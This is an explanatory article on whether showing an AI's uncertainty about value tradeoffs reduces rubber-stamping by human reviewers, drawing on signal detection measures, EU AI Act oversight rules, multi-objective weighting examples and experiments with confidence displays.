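# Does displaying an AI's uncertainty about value tradeoffs reduce rubber-stamping by human reviewers?

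## Rubber-stamping and how it is measured

Organisations that let AI systems recommend consequential actions often have a person approve them first, an arrangement called human oversight or "human in the loop". In facial recognition, for example, software compares a camera image with a database and proposes a match. An officer then compares the two faces and confirms or rejects the match before anyone acts on it. The officer is the reviewer, the person who must accept, change or reject the recommendation. A reviewer who is also accountable for the system's use is an overseer. The worry is that reviewers approve recommendations without really looking. One proposed remedy is to show them where the AI is unsure, especially where its recommendation depends on how it weighs conflicting goals.

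Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without scrutiny that could have led to its rejection. Suppose two officers confirm the same correct match from face-recognition software. One compares the ears, the hairline and the distance between the eyes, while the other reads a score of 94% and clicks. Their records look identical, but the second officer is rubber-stamping, because only the first would have had a chance of noticing if the software had proposed a lookalike. Speed alone does not distinguish them, since a practised examiner may need only seconds to compare faces. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, draw the same contrast with two fictional forensic analysts who name the same suspect, one by agreeing with a high-confidence recommendation and the other by exploring rival readings of the evidence without a recommendation.

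### The terms

Psychologists attribute much rubber-stamping to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The bias is older than AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it has long been documented in aviation and describe it as mainly a problem of misplaced attention, affected by tiredness, workload, training and interface design.

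Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Both are behaviors, whereas trust is a feeling. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. When they classify reported incidents, though, they count any use of AI without adequate verification as overreliance, which is closer to rubber-stamping. By the first definition, overreliance and rubber-stamping can each occur without the other. An officer who approves a correct match without checking it has rubber-stamped but not overrelied. If the match is a lookalike and the officer accepts it after careful study, that is overreliance without rubber-stamping.

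Verification means looking at the underlying data, here the two photographs, before accepting. Discrimination is how well a reviewer tells good recommendations from bad ones, which is separate from how often the reviewer accepts them. People differ widely in this ability. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), a study led by David Dobolyi found that the people who scored highest on tests of face recognition agreed most with face-matching algorithms. A reviewer who is poor at recognizing faces could verify every match and still accept the bad ones.

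A display can convey two kinds of uncertainty. Prediction uncertainty is doubt about what is true or what will happen, such as whether two photographs show different people, and someone could in principle find out the answer. Value-tradeoff uncertainty is doubt about weights, the numbers that set how much each of several conflicting objectives, such as survival and cost, counts in scoring a recommendation. For example, a tool that recommends for or against another round of chemotherapy for a frail patient may forecast very accurately that the treatment would add four months of life on average, most of them with nausea and fatigue. Its recommendation still depends on how much comfort matters relative to survival, and no later scan will reveal the correct weight. Most experiments on displayed uncertainty have studied prediction uncertainty.

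### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing

The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations a reviewer approves, does not show how well the reviewer tells right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 5, all of them wrong, while Reviewer B rejects 20, of which 2 are wrong. B looks tougher, with an acceptance rate of 80% against A's 95%, but catches only two of the ten errors to A's five and also rejects 18 good recommendations. B has rejected 20% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones, the same result that rejecting every fifth case without reading it would produce on average. If every mistaken decision counts the same, A makes 5 mistakes and B makes 26, compared with 10 for someone who approves all 100 unread.

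Accepting nearly every recommendation can be good policy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking and finds that a tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate. A reviewer should accept almost every recommendation from a system that is right 99 times in 100, so a 99% acceptance rate doesn't show whether the reviewer checked carefully or didn't check at all.

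Signal detection theory, a standard tool of perception research, separates the two things that the acceptance rate mixes up. Treat each wrong recommendation as the signal and each rejection as a claim to have spotted one. Let *H* be the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects and *F* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

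where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. The first quantity, *d′*, measures discrimination, and zero means that the reviewer cannot tell wrong from right at all. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence of error the reviewer demands before rejecting; a higher value means a greater willingness to accept.

For B, *H* and *F* are both 0.2, so *d′* is 0 and *c* is 0.84. A's scores can't be calculated directly, because A never rejected a right recommendation and z(0) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies these formulas to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the usual correction, which is to add one half to each count and one to each total. With this correction, A has a *d′* of about 2.5 and a *c* of about 1.3, while B has a *d′* of about 0.1 and a *c*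 of about 0.8, so A is more willing to accept recommendations and much better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Ten errors are too few to estimate such a score precisely, since catching five of them is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. An office whose AI errs once in a hundred cases would have to audit about 5,000 decisions to see 50 errors, unless it planted errors on purpose.

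The same framework says how willing to accept a reviewer ought to be. Leaving aside any credit for correct decisions, the best policy is to reject when the evidence is at least β* times likelier under a wrong recommendation than under a right one, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{cost of rejecting a right one}}{\text{cost of accepting a wrong one}}$$

If 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and both kinds of error are equally bad, β* is 9, and the reviewer should accept doubtful cases. If accepting a wrong recommendation is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, β* falls to 1. The proper acceptance rate therefore depends on a value judgment, even when the recommendations are purely factual.

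An interface can shift reviewers' criterion without changing their discrimination. Benk and Miller asked 290 people recruited online whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, a factual question with a known answer, and gave some of them AI help that was right 70% of the time. People who saw a recommendation required less evidence before saying a theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation and uncertainty cues. Neither discrimination nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the shift. The result gives some reason to doubt that better-informed reviewers are stricter. However, saying a theme is present is not quite the same as accepting advice, and the cues came with the explanation, so their separate effect is unknown.

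### What experimenters record

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong recommendations accepted, as a share of all wrong ones (A 50%, B 80%) | Whether the reviewer looked |
| Rejection of right advice | Right recommendations rejected, as a share of all right ones (A 0%, B 20%) | Whether the cause was the case or a general distrust |
| Verification rate | Share of cases in which the reviewer opens the underlying data before deciding | Whether looking could have changed the decision |
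| Time spent | Seconds from seeing the recommendation to deciding | Whether the time went on checking or on puzzling over the screen |
| Switching after advice | Share of first answers that the reviewer changes on seeing the advice | Whether the change was for the better |

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement on which measures to use. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Eight reported how often people switched answers, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they were right to switch. Two finer measures address this by separating cases according to who was right at the start. Relative AI reliance is how often reviewers switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often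 reviewers kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases provide no information about reliance.

To observe switching, an experimenter must collect a reviewer's answer before showing the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 studies did so. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes reviewers think before they accept advice. In many workplaces, reviewers see the AI's answer first, so laboratory studies may understate how much rubber-stamping happens there. However, answering first does not reliably protect against rubber-stamping. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a heart-sound trial in which it did not improve physicians' performance.

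Decision time is an equally unreliable measure. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds when they received one, with no significant difference in accuracy. Questionnaires are weaker still, because they don't record what people accepted. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* that 57 of 140 healthcare studies measured trust, and 41 of those did so by asking people about it.

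Measuring how often reviewers accept wrong advice or reject right advice requires knowing the correct answers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but people can disagree about which outputs are unfair. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from that paper in which ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the AI shortlists three women and four men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% minimum set by the system's provider. The shortlist is unfair by the provider's rule, but the employer may judge it fair, and one more woman on the list would have made the rates equal. EU non-discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context. It is therefore unclear whether a reviewer who approves this shortlist has overrelied on the AI. Ibrahim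 and colleagues expect overreliance on ethical questions to be harder to detect for this reason, and potentially more consequential. An experimenter can still record whether the reviewer looked at the applications, for how long, and whether the advice changed the reviewer's mind.

### What the law requires of reviewers

Lawmakers have begun to regulate the quality of review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may follow the system automatically or rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before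 the deployer (the organisation using the system) acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt from that rule where the law considers it disproportionate, so the officers in the opening example may well work alone. Article 14 does not mention displays of uncertainty.

None of this is binding yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the so-called Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design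 later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Awareness of a bias is a weak requirement, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone can easily enforce it. A single decision rarely proves automation bias, so courts would probably depend on expert witnesses, who might check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. The duty also falls on the provider, while the deployer controls workload and staffing. Laux and Ruschemeier see a perverse incentive in this arrangement. A provider could protect itself by notifying reviewers of doubts about the output, which pushes them to overcorrect. The deployer and the people affected would then be harmed when reviewers reject good recommendations. An uncertainty display built to protect the provider in this way would produce reviewers like B.

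*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes rules that Colorado adopted in November 2026 for a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rules presume that an AI score influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed the score before or while deciding. An employer who disputes this needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time the recruiter had and whether the recruiter had authority to disagree. The first two kinds of evidence are close to verification rates and decision times.

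### Two rival expectations

Displaying uncertainty might prompt reviewers to scrutinize recommendations more closely. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, and suggest that communicating uncertainty may be a prerequisite for effective oversight. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that risk scores give an impression of certainty that may discourage professionals from consulting colleagues, so a display that removed this impression might lead them to consult again. If displayed uncertainty does prompt scrutiny, *d′* should rise, because reviewers would catch more of the ten wrong recommendations without discarding more of the ninety right ones. A lower acceptance rate alone would not show that reviewers had become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

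The rival expectation is that the display overloads reviewers, who then skip it, or gives them a new reason to accept the AI's output, because a system that shows its uncertainty seems to have already accounted for it. Existing reviews partly support both expectations. Strong and colleagues identified 53 healthcare studies in which explanations or uncertainty displays were prominent. Of these, 38 reported better interpretability and diagnostic accuracy, and 22 reported that some formats added mental load or induced overreliance, so at least seven reported both. Raees and Papangelis list showing AI uncertainty among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance, but they base this on a single study.

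## How a conflict between objectives becomes something a display can show

A display can show reviewers uncertainty about a value tradeoff only if someone computes it, and systems with several objectives often discard that uncertainty before making a recommendation. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses the example of a self-driving car's planning software. The software scores each possible path on safety, comfort, progress and energy use, combines the weighted scores into one number and picks the path with the best number. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the resulting weights are a defensible judgment about who should bear which risks.

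### From scores to a flip point

Take the frail patient who may have another round of chemotherapy, and suppose that a system compares four treatments. It scores each one on survival and on comfort, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). It then multiplies each score by the weight of that objective, adds the results and ranks the treatments by their totals. If *w* is the weight on survival and the weights sum to 1, the total is

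$$U = w \times \text{survival} + (1 - w) \times \text{comfort}$$

| Option (invented scores) | Survival | Comfort | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full chemotherapy | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| B: comfort-focused care | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| C: reduced dose | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| D: an older drug | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The system can drop D without using any weights, because B is better on both objectives. The other three form the Pareto set. An option belongs to this set if no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Choosing one option in the set over another therefore means accepting a worse result on at least one objective.

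A's total is 0.4 + 0.5w and B's is 0.8 − 0.2w, so A leads B by 0.7w − 0.4. The lead is zero at the flip point, w = 4/7, or about 0.57. The system recommends B below that weight and A above it. At a weight of 0.7 the system recommends A, and a reviewer who sees only that recommendation can't tell that a weight of 0.55 would have reversed it.

C is in the Pareto set but doesn't win at any weight. At the flip point, where the winning score is lowest, A and B both score 0.69 and C scores 0.66. In *ParetoChat*, Ceyhan (2026) notes that weighted sums can miss Pareto options in this way and describes methods that find them, for example by searching near a target the user names. A display listing only the winners under different weights would leave out C, the reduced dose, which some patients would want.

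Ceyhan also warns that weights are hard to interpret, because their effect depends on the scales of the objectives. Suppose the system compared only A and B, and on each objective gave the better one a 1 and the worse one a 0. The flip point would move to 0.5, though the treatments had not changed. A doctor who says survival should count for 55% would get B on the original scale and A on the new one. To set a weight sensibly, the doctor has to know how much survival or comfort one point on each scale represents.

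### What the 76% measures

Suppose that nobody can name the exact weight, but everyone accepts that it lies between 0.5 and 0.8. If every weight in that range is equally likely, the share that favours A is

$$\frac{0.8 - 4/7}{0.8 - 0.5} \approx 0.76$$

Decision analysts call this share a rank acceptability index, which *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) defines as the share of settings that give an option a particular rank.

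The 76% would be the probability that A is the right treatment only if there were one correct weight and the even spread from 0.5 to 0.8 reflected real evidence about where it lay. A forecaster who gives a 76% chance of rain can check how often it rains on such days, but following up patients would not show how often the correct weight was above 0.57. If this patient's own weight is 0.55, B suits the patient better, regardless of the 76% figure.

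The answer also depends largely on the range. If the analyst knows nothing about anyone's preferences and lets *w* run from 0 to 1, the share favouring A drops to 43%, and B comes out ahead. Keeping the original range but making its lower half twice as likely as its upper half gives 68%. The index always depends on a distribution over weights, as the definitions in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) show. The share also doesn't show the size of either option's lead. B leads by only 0.05 at a weight of 0.5, while A leads by 0.16 at 0.8.

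Doubt about facts can also affect this figure. If A's survival score should have been 0.85, the flip point rises to 0.62 and the share favouring A falls to 62%. Software can vary the scores and the weights together and show one percentage, but the reviewer could not tell from it whether another scan would help.

### Where the range of weights comes from

The most direct way to learn how people weigh conflicting objectives is to ask them. Their answers can vary because they disagree with each other or because each of them is unsure. A display should distinguish the two, since ten clinicians with firm but different views need a discussion, while one patient who is wavering may need time.

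People also don't apply the same weights in every case. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) asked 1,649 US adults to choose between two possible AI responses in each of ten conflicts. Each conflict was between two of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Everyone judged each conflict twice, with the options in reverse order the second time, and about a fifth of the choices changed. Among the 504 people who never switched, only 23% made choices that fitted a single ranking of the five values, compared with the 12% expected from random choices. The weights a patient gives when deciding about chemotherapy may therefore be a poor guide to the same patient's wishes about resuscitation.

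A second source is disagreement among reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of AI responses, then scores new responses. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares the main ways of estimating uncertainty in the scores. It reports that the usual method is to train several models from different random starting points and measure how much their scores differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten models with identical training still scored the same responses differently.

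Disagreement among reward models mostly measures how little data the models had, which is prediction uncertainty about what people prefer. Suppose that 52% of people prefer one response and 48% the other. With enough data, every reward model would learn to score the first response about 0.08 higher on the standard scale. The models would agree almost perfectly, and a display built on their disagreement would show hardly any uncertainty about a question that splits people nearly in half. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats disagreement among models as a sign of thin data, and disagreement among the people who labelled the data as a sign that the objective itself is ambiguous. *RewardUQ* found that a reward model's size and the model it was built from had the largest effect on performance. A developer who replaced the underlying model could change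 the displayed uncertainty even though nobody's values had changed.

Developers can also estimate a language model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) defines this confidence as the share of answers that match the most frequent one. The method needs no access to the model's internals. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models answered each moral question about healthcare ten times, and the typical model gave its most common answer 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the question.

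Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared models with people on a starker value judgment, choosing which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 such pairs, people chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. Each model judged every pair 60 times and made its own less frequent choice in 0.2% to 6.2% of its answers, depending on the model. When the researchers added a way to express indecision, such as flipping a coin, the models seldom used it. Further training on a small set of human decisions made them express indecision more often but didn't fully reproduce the human pattern.

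Repeated sampling measures how stable a model's output is, which depends partly on technical settings. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so the same prompt gives nearly the same answer every time and the measured confidence approaches 100% on any question. Rewording the prompt is a tougher test. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), models and human experts identified the values expressed in ethnographic material. Two of the models varied less across prompts than the experts varied among themselves. A third, DeepSeek, varied about as much as the experts did, but often over different values, so even the right amount of uncertainty can direct a reviewer to the wrong values.

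The simplest way to find out what weights a model used is to ask it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues tested the accuracy of such reports in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options, such as condos, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five attributes, which the training data never stated. The researchers inferred the weights each model had learned from its later choices, and separately asked the model to report them. The reported and inferred weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement. After the models were trained on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75, even for characters whose weights were not in those examples.

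A model can also make good choices without accurately reporting the weights behind them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, ran a similar experiment on an open model at two stages of training. At the earlier stage, its choices tracked the intended weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights it was using. At the later stage, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Some smaller models from the same family chose about as well but ended up with reports that ran opposite to the weights they were using. A reviewer can't tell from a fluent statement about weights whether it is accurate. These experiments concerned consumer preferences, such as the noise of a washing machine, and they give no reason to expect more accurate reports about survival and comfort.

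### Divided people and near-unanimous models

Mitic and colleagues also put their ten value conflicts to 27 AI models and kept the 23 that answered consistently enough to profile. They gave each model 21 wordings of every conflict, with the options in both orders. The human majorities ranged from 52% to 74%. In five conflicts, most of the models' answers matched the human majority. The share was 65% in one conflict between helpfulness and equity, and between 87% and 99% in the other four. In the remaining five conflicts, fewer than half of the models' answers matched the human majority.

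In one conflict, a person wanted to replace chemotherapy with an alternative treatment. Of the people who gave the same answer both times, 62% preferred the response that put honesty before the person's autonomy, compared with 99% of the models' answers. If a display reported the 99% as confidence, a reviewer would think the matter was settled, even though more than a third of those people had chosen the other response. Consulting several models would not have revealed the disagreement, because the 99% already combined answers from 23 models by six developers.

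These shares pool answers across models and wordings, so none of them measures a single model's confidence. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the human spread comes from asking many different people. One person with firm convictions would give the same answer 60 times without being overconfident. A stable answer is therefore not a defect in itself, but it doesn't show that people agree or that the rejected option is unreasonable.

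Asking a model to list the considerations on each side may not fully correct this. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the reasons people and models gave for their judgments on moral dilemmas. People's reasons drew on a wider range of values, scoring 0.57 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.46 for the models.

### When no weight is correct

All these methods look for a weight or a range of weights. Wang argues that some choices have no correct weight because the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The classic case is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his elderly mother. Even a perfect forecast of both outcomes would have left him without a preference.

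Philosophers detect incommensurable options with the small-improvement test. Suppose a reviewer has no preference between A and B, and a new drug then raises A's survival score from 0.90 to 0.91. If A and B had been equally good, the reviewer should now prefer A. A reviewer who still has no preference must have found them incommensurable. A single weighted sum can't represent this state, because it makes A and B equal at exactly one weight, and at that weight the slightest improvement to either option breaks the tie.

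The standard measures of conflict don't identify these choices either. Wang points out that preventing an atrocity and eating a slice of cake can both belong to a Pareto set, since each offers something the other lacks, yet the choice between them is easy. An even split in a model's answers could come from incommensurable options, equally good options, or missing information.

As a remedy, Wang proposes giving the system several acceptable sets of weights and having it state a preference only when the same option scores highest under all of them. B scores higher with a survival weight of 0.5 and A with 0.8, so the system would flag the choice as hard. Raising A's survival score to 0.95 would not change that, because B would still score higher at 0.5. The proposal therefore passes the small-improvement test, though it is a concept that Wang has not built. It uses the same range of weights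 as the 76% figure, but if every weight in that range is acceptable, the choice is hard whether 76% or 51% of them favour A.

Some philosophers reply that one option is always better and that people just don't know which. A strict utilitarian, who measures everything in units of welfare, would also deny that the options are incommensurable. The more practical reply is that someone must still decide. The patient either starts chemotherapy or doesn't, and waiting is also a choice. Wang accepts this and lists three ways to proceed: refer the choice to a person, pick at random, or build an AI that can revise its own objectives until it has a preference. Referring choices to a person defeats the purpose of a self-driving car, which faces too many of them too quickly. Random picks are easy to make and may be fair, but they seem wrong for grave decisions. An AI that revises its own objectives could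 come to pursue goals its users never wanted.

When a reviewer is already involved, the obvious course is to refer the decision to them, and the display should then make clear that the system has not settled the question. Institutions can also set weights as a matter of policy. Incommensurability is no reason to avoid this, though it is a reason not to present the chosen weights as the only correct ones. Wang cites a simulation of US liver transplants in which Bertsimas and colleagues compared hundreds of rules for how far a donated organ should travel. Wider sharing gives sicker patients a fairer chance but means longer journeys for the organs. The researchers eliminated the rules that others beat on every count and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

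### Tools for exploring tradeoffs

Interactive tools let people find an acceptable tradeoff by trying out options instead of stating a weight in advance. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents one in which the user sets a target and a strict limit for each objective. A clinician planning internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer, for instance, might aim to cover 95% of the tumour and refuse anything below 90%, with similar bounds on the dose to the bladder. The tool shows a few Pareto-optimal options, the user moves one bound, and the tool updates its estimate of what the user wants. It also relaxes the limits slightly to look for better options that the user may have missed.

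Chen and colleagues tested the tool on 21 people recruited online, who chose magazine cover images that balanced realism against vivid colour. By the second round, users had come closer to the best image than when they compared pairs or ranked every image. The advantage over ranking only a few images was not statistically significant. Users trusted the tool more than the alternatives but found it more tiring, rating the mental effort at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.25 to 3.00 for the other methods. In a separate test, one expert used the tool on three past radiotherapy cases with six objectives and found plans that scored, on average, 11% higher than the clinically approved ones. The comparisons on standard benchmark problems used simulated users.

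The image task gave people an editorial goal, such as high realism, so it tested whether they could reach a given tradeoff, not whether they could decide which one they wanted. Chen and colleagues also took it as a sign of confidence when people stopped soon after a good option appeared. A reviewer who does the same could be rubber-stamping, and the study didn't include wrong recommendations, which would have distinguished the two.

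Ceyhan's ParetoChat replaces the sliders with conversation. A user can ask for something "in between" two earlier solutions, and a language model turns the request into weights or limits for conventional optimization software. In the benchmark test, another language model played the decision maker instead of a human, and learned a hidden set of preferences by requesting solutions and seeing how each one scored. ParetoChat needed to show it five to seven solutions on average, compared with roughly 9 to 25 for two established methods, but the final choices made with it were often worse, especially when the hidden preferences were not a simple weighted sum.

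Ceyhan also applied ParetoChat to two past cases from a food-delivery company, each involving several hundred orders to be assigned to couriers. In one, the tool showed that accepting 14 more minutes of total delivery delay would save 31 minutes of travel to restaurants. In the other, the user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay, but the tool responded with weighted compromises until the user named the correct mathematical method. ParetoChat shows how it has translated each request, so users who understand the weights can catch such a mistake, but those who turned to conversation because weights are confusing may miss it.

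## What a confidence figure does to a reviewer's decision

A confidence display shows how likely the AI's answer is to be correct, as a number, colour or phrase. Researchers have tested these displays on tasks with checkable answers, such as logic puzzles, medical facts and noisy pictures, so the findings concern uncertainty about predictions, not value judgments.

### When checking is worth its cost

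Checking takes time, so a sensible reviewer doesn't check everything. Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is right, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong one, *d* the chance that checking catches an error, and *c* the cost of checking (not the criterion from signal detection, which shares the letter). Checking pays when

$$(1 - p) \times L \times d > c$$

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. The rule leaves out the risk that a reviewer who checks will reject a good recommendation, which would make checking less attractive.

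Suppose that accepting a wrong face match counts as a loss of 100, comparing the photographs counts as a loss of 4, and the comparison catches half of the wrong matches. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the confidence is below 92%. An officer who sees 95% expects a check to prevent a loss of only 2.5, and skips it. If the software is right only 80% of the time on such matches, the expected loss is 20 without the check and 14 with it (4 for the check and 10 for the errors it misses). The opposite mistake does less harm in this example, because an officer who sees 80% when the truth is 95% checks needlessly and raises the expected loss only from 5 to 6.5.

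An accurate figure also shows where checking is unnecessary. If half of the matches have a 99% chance of being right and the other half an 81% chance, an officer who knows only the average, 90%, should check them all, at an expected loss of 9 per match. An officer who sees the separate figures should check only the 81% matches, which lowers the expected loss to 7.25. Slightly more wrong matches get through, 5.25 in every 100 instead of 5, but the officer does half as much checking.

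That officer approves half of the matches without looking at them, which is rubber-stamping. A good confidence display can therefore increase rubber-stamping and still improve the overall result, if the unchecked cases are the ones that didn't need a check.

### People follow the figure even when it is wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer, then saw a suggestion from a supposed AI that was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and could change their minds. The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that half were right. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, but by only 2 points when the label was misleading.

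Misleading labels also increased automation bias. Fregosi and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio comparing how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. The ratio was 0.14 with matching labels and 0.46 with misleading ones. The effect on underreliance, where people kept a wrong answer despite right advice, was larger. A similar ratio was 0.54 with matching labels and 6.29 when misleading labels attached low confidence to right advice.

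The 20-point gain is larger than good calibration would produce in a real system. When a calibrated AI shows 80% confidence, it is still wrong in a fifth of those cases, whereas the matching labels in this experiment were right every time. Each puzzle also had the same label for everyone, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

Participants readily followed the confidence labels, even though the labels were nearly worthless as a guide. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was accurate in eight and misleading in seven, and nobody told the participants this. They also rated the AI as more useful when it showed high confidence.

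Feedback did not prevent this in an earlier experiment on recognising images. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 people to sort 192 noisy pictures into 16 categories and told them the correct answer after each one. Each person worked with one of three image classifiers. Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier but lowered them by 23% with the worst. People using the worst classifier also switched to its advice more often when they saw its confidence than when they did not.

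Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the least accurate classifier's misleading confidence scores caused the harm, but they could not separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy because this classifier was also the worst calibrated. Their confidence display also shaded every plausible category, while the plain display highlighted only one, so part of the effect may come from seeing the alternatives.

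Some researchers have proposed deliberately exaggerating an AI's confidence. Fregosi and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that making an AI look more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy. This can work when people give good advice too little weight. In high-stakes work, the risk is that a reviewer who sees an inflated figure will also skip checks worth making.

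Confidence figures are often exaggerated by accident. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI must pick it out from 24 and place it. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, picked the right piece 53% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned to its choices averaged 97%. When the researchers separately asked the model to assign probabilities across all the pieces, its average confidence in the chosen piece fell to 55%.

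### Calibrated figures that still don't separate right from wrong

Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence figure useful for deciding which cases to check. A system that is right 90% of the time could display 90% on every case and be perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer would have no reason to check one case before another. To guide checking, confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

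GPT-4.1's raw probabilities scored 0.64 on this measure, and the belief it stated when asked scored 0.65. A statistical correction fixed the model's overconfidence by lowering its average confidence to 53%, in line with its accuracy. But the corrected figure was no better a guide to which moves were wrong, scoring 0.62.

When Poelitz and colleagues added similar pieces to the board, the accuracy of all three models dropped sharply, but their stated uncertainty hardly rose. The models often shifted their confidence to one of the look-alikes instead of dividing it among them. If face-recognition software behaves the same way, a confidence display would fail to warn an officer when the software has found a look-alike, which is when the officer most needs a warning.

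Poelitz and colleagues then tested how such uncertainty affects people's decisions. They showed 210 participants recordings of the game and asked whether they would accept each of the AI's moves. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Most participants couldn't see the board, so they had to judge from the AI's message, and each group saw a different version of that message.

| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | *d′* | Criterion |
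|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 36% | 74% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 50% | 60% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The original message and the board itself | 30% | 65% | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The values in the last two columns are approximate because they were calculated by applying the signal detection formulas to average acceptance rates. Both kinds of hedge made people equally reluctant to accept, with a criterion of about 0.1. But discrimination was about 1.0 when the hedges marked only wrong moves, and 0.3 when they depended on the model's own uncertainty. Acceptance of wrong moves was well below 78% with both kinds of hedge, so someone who looked only at that rate would conclude that both had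 worked.

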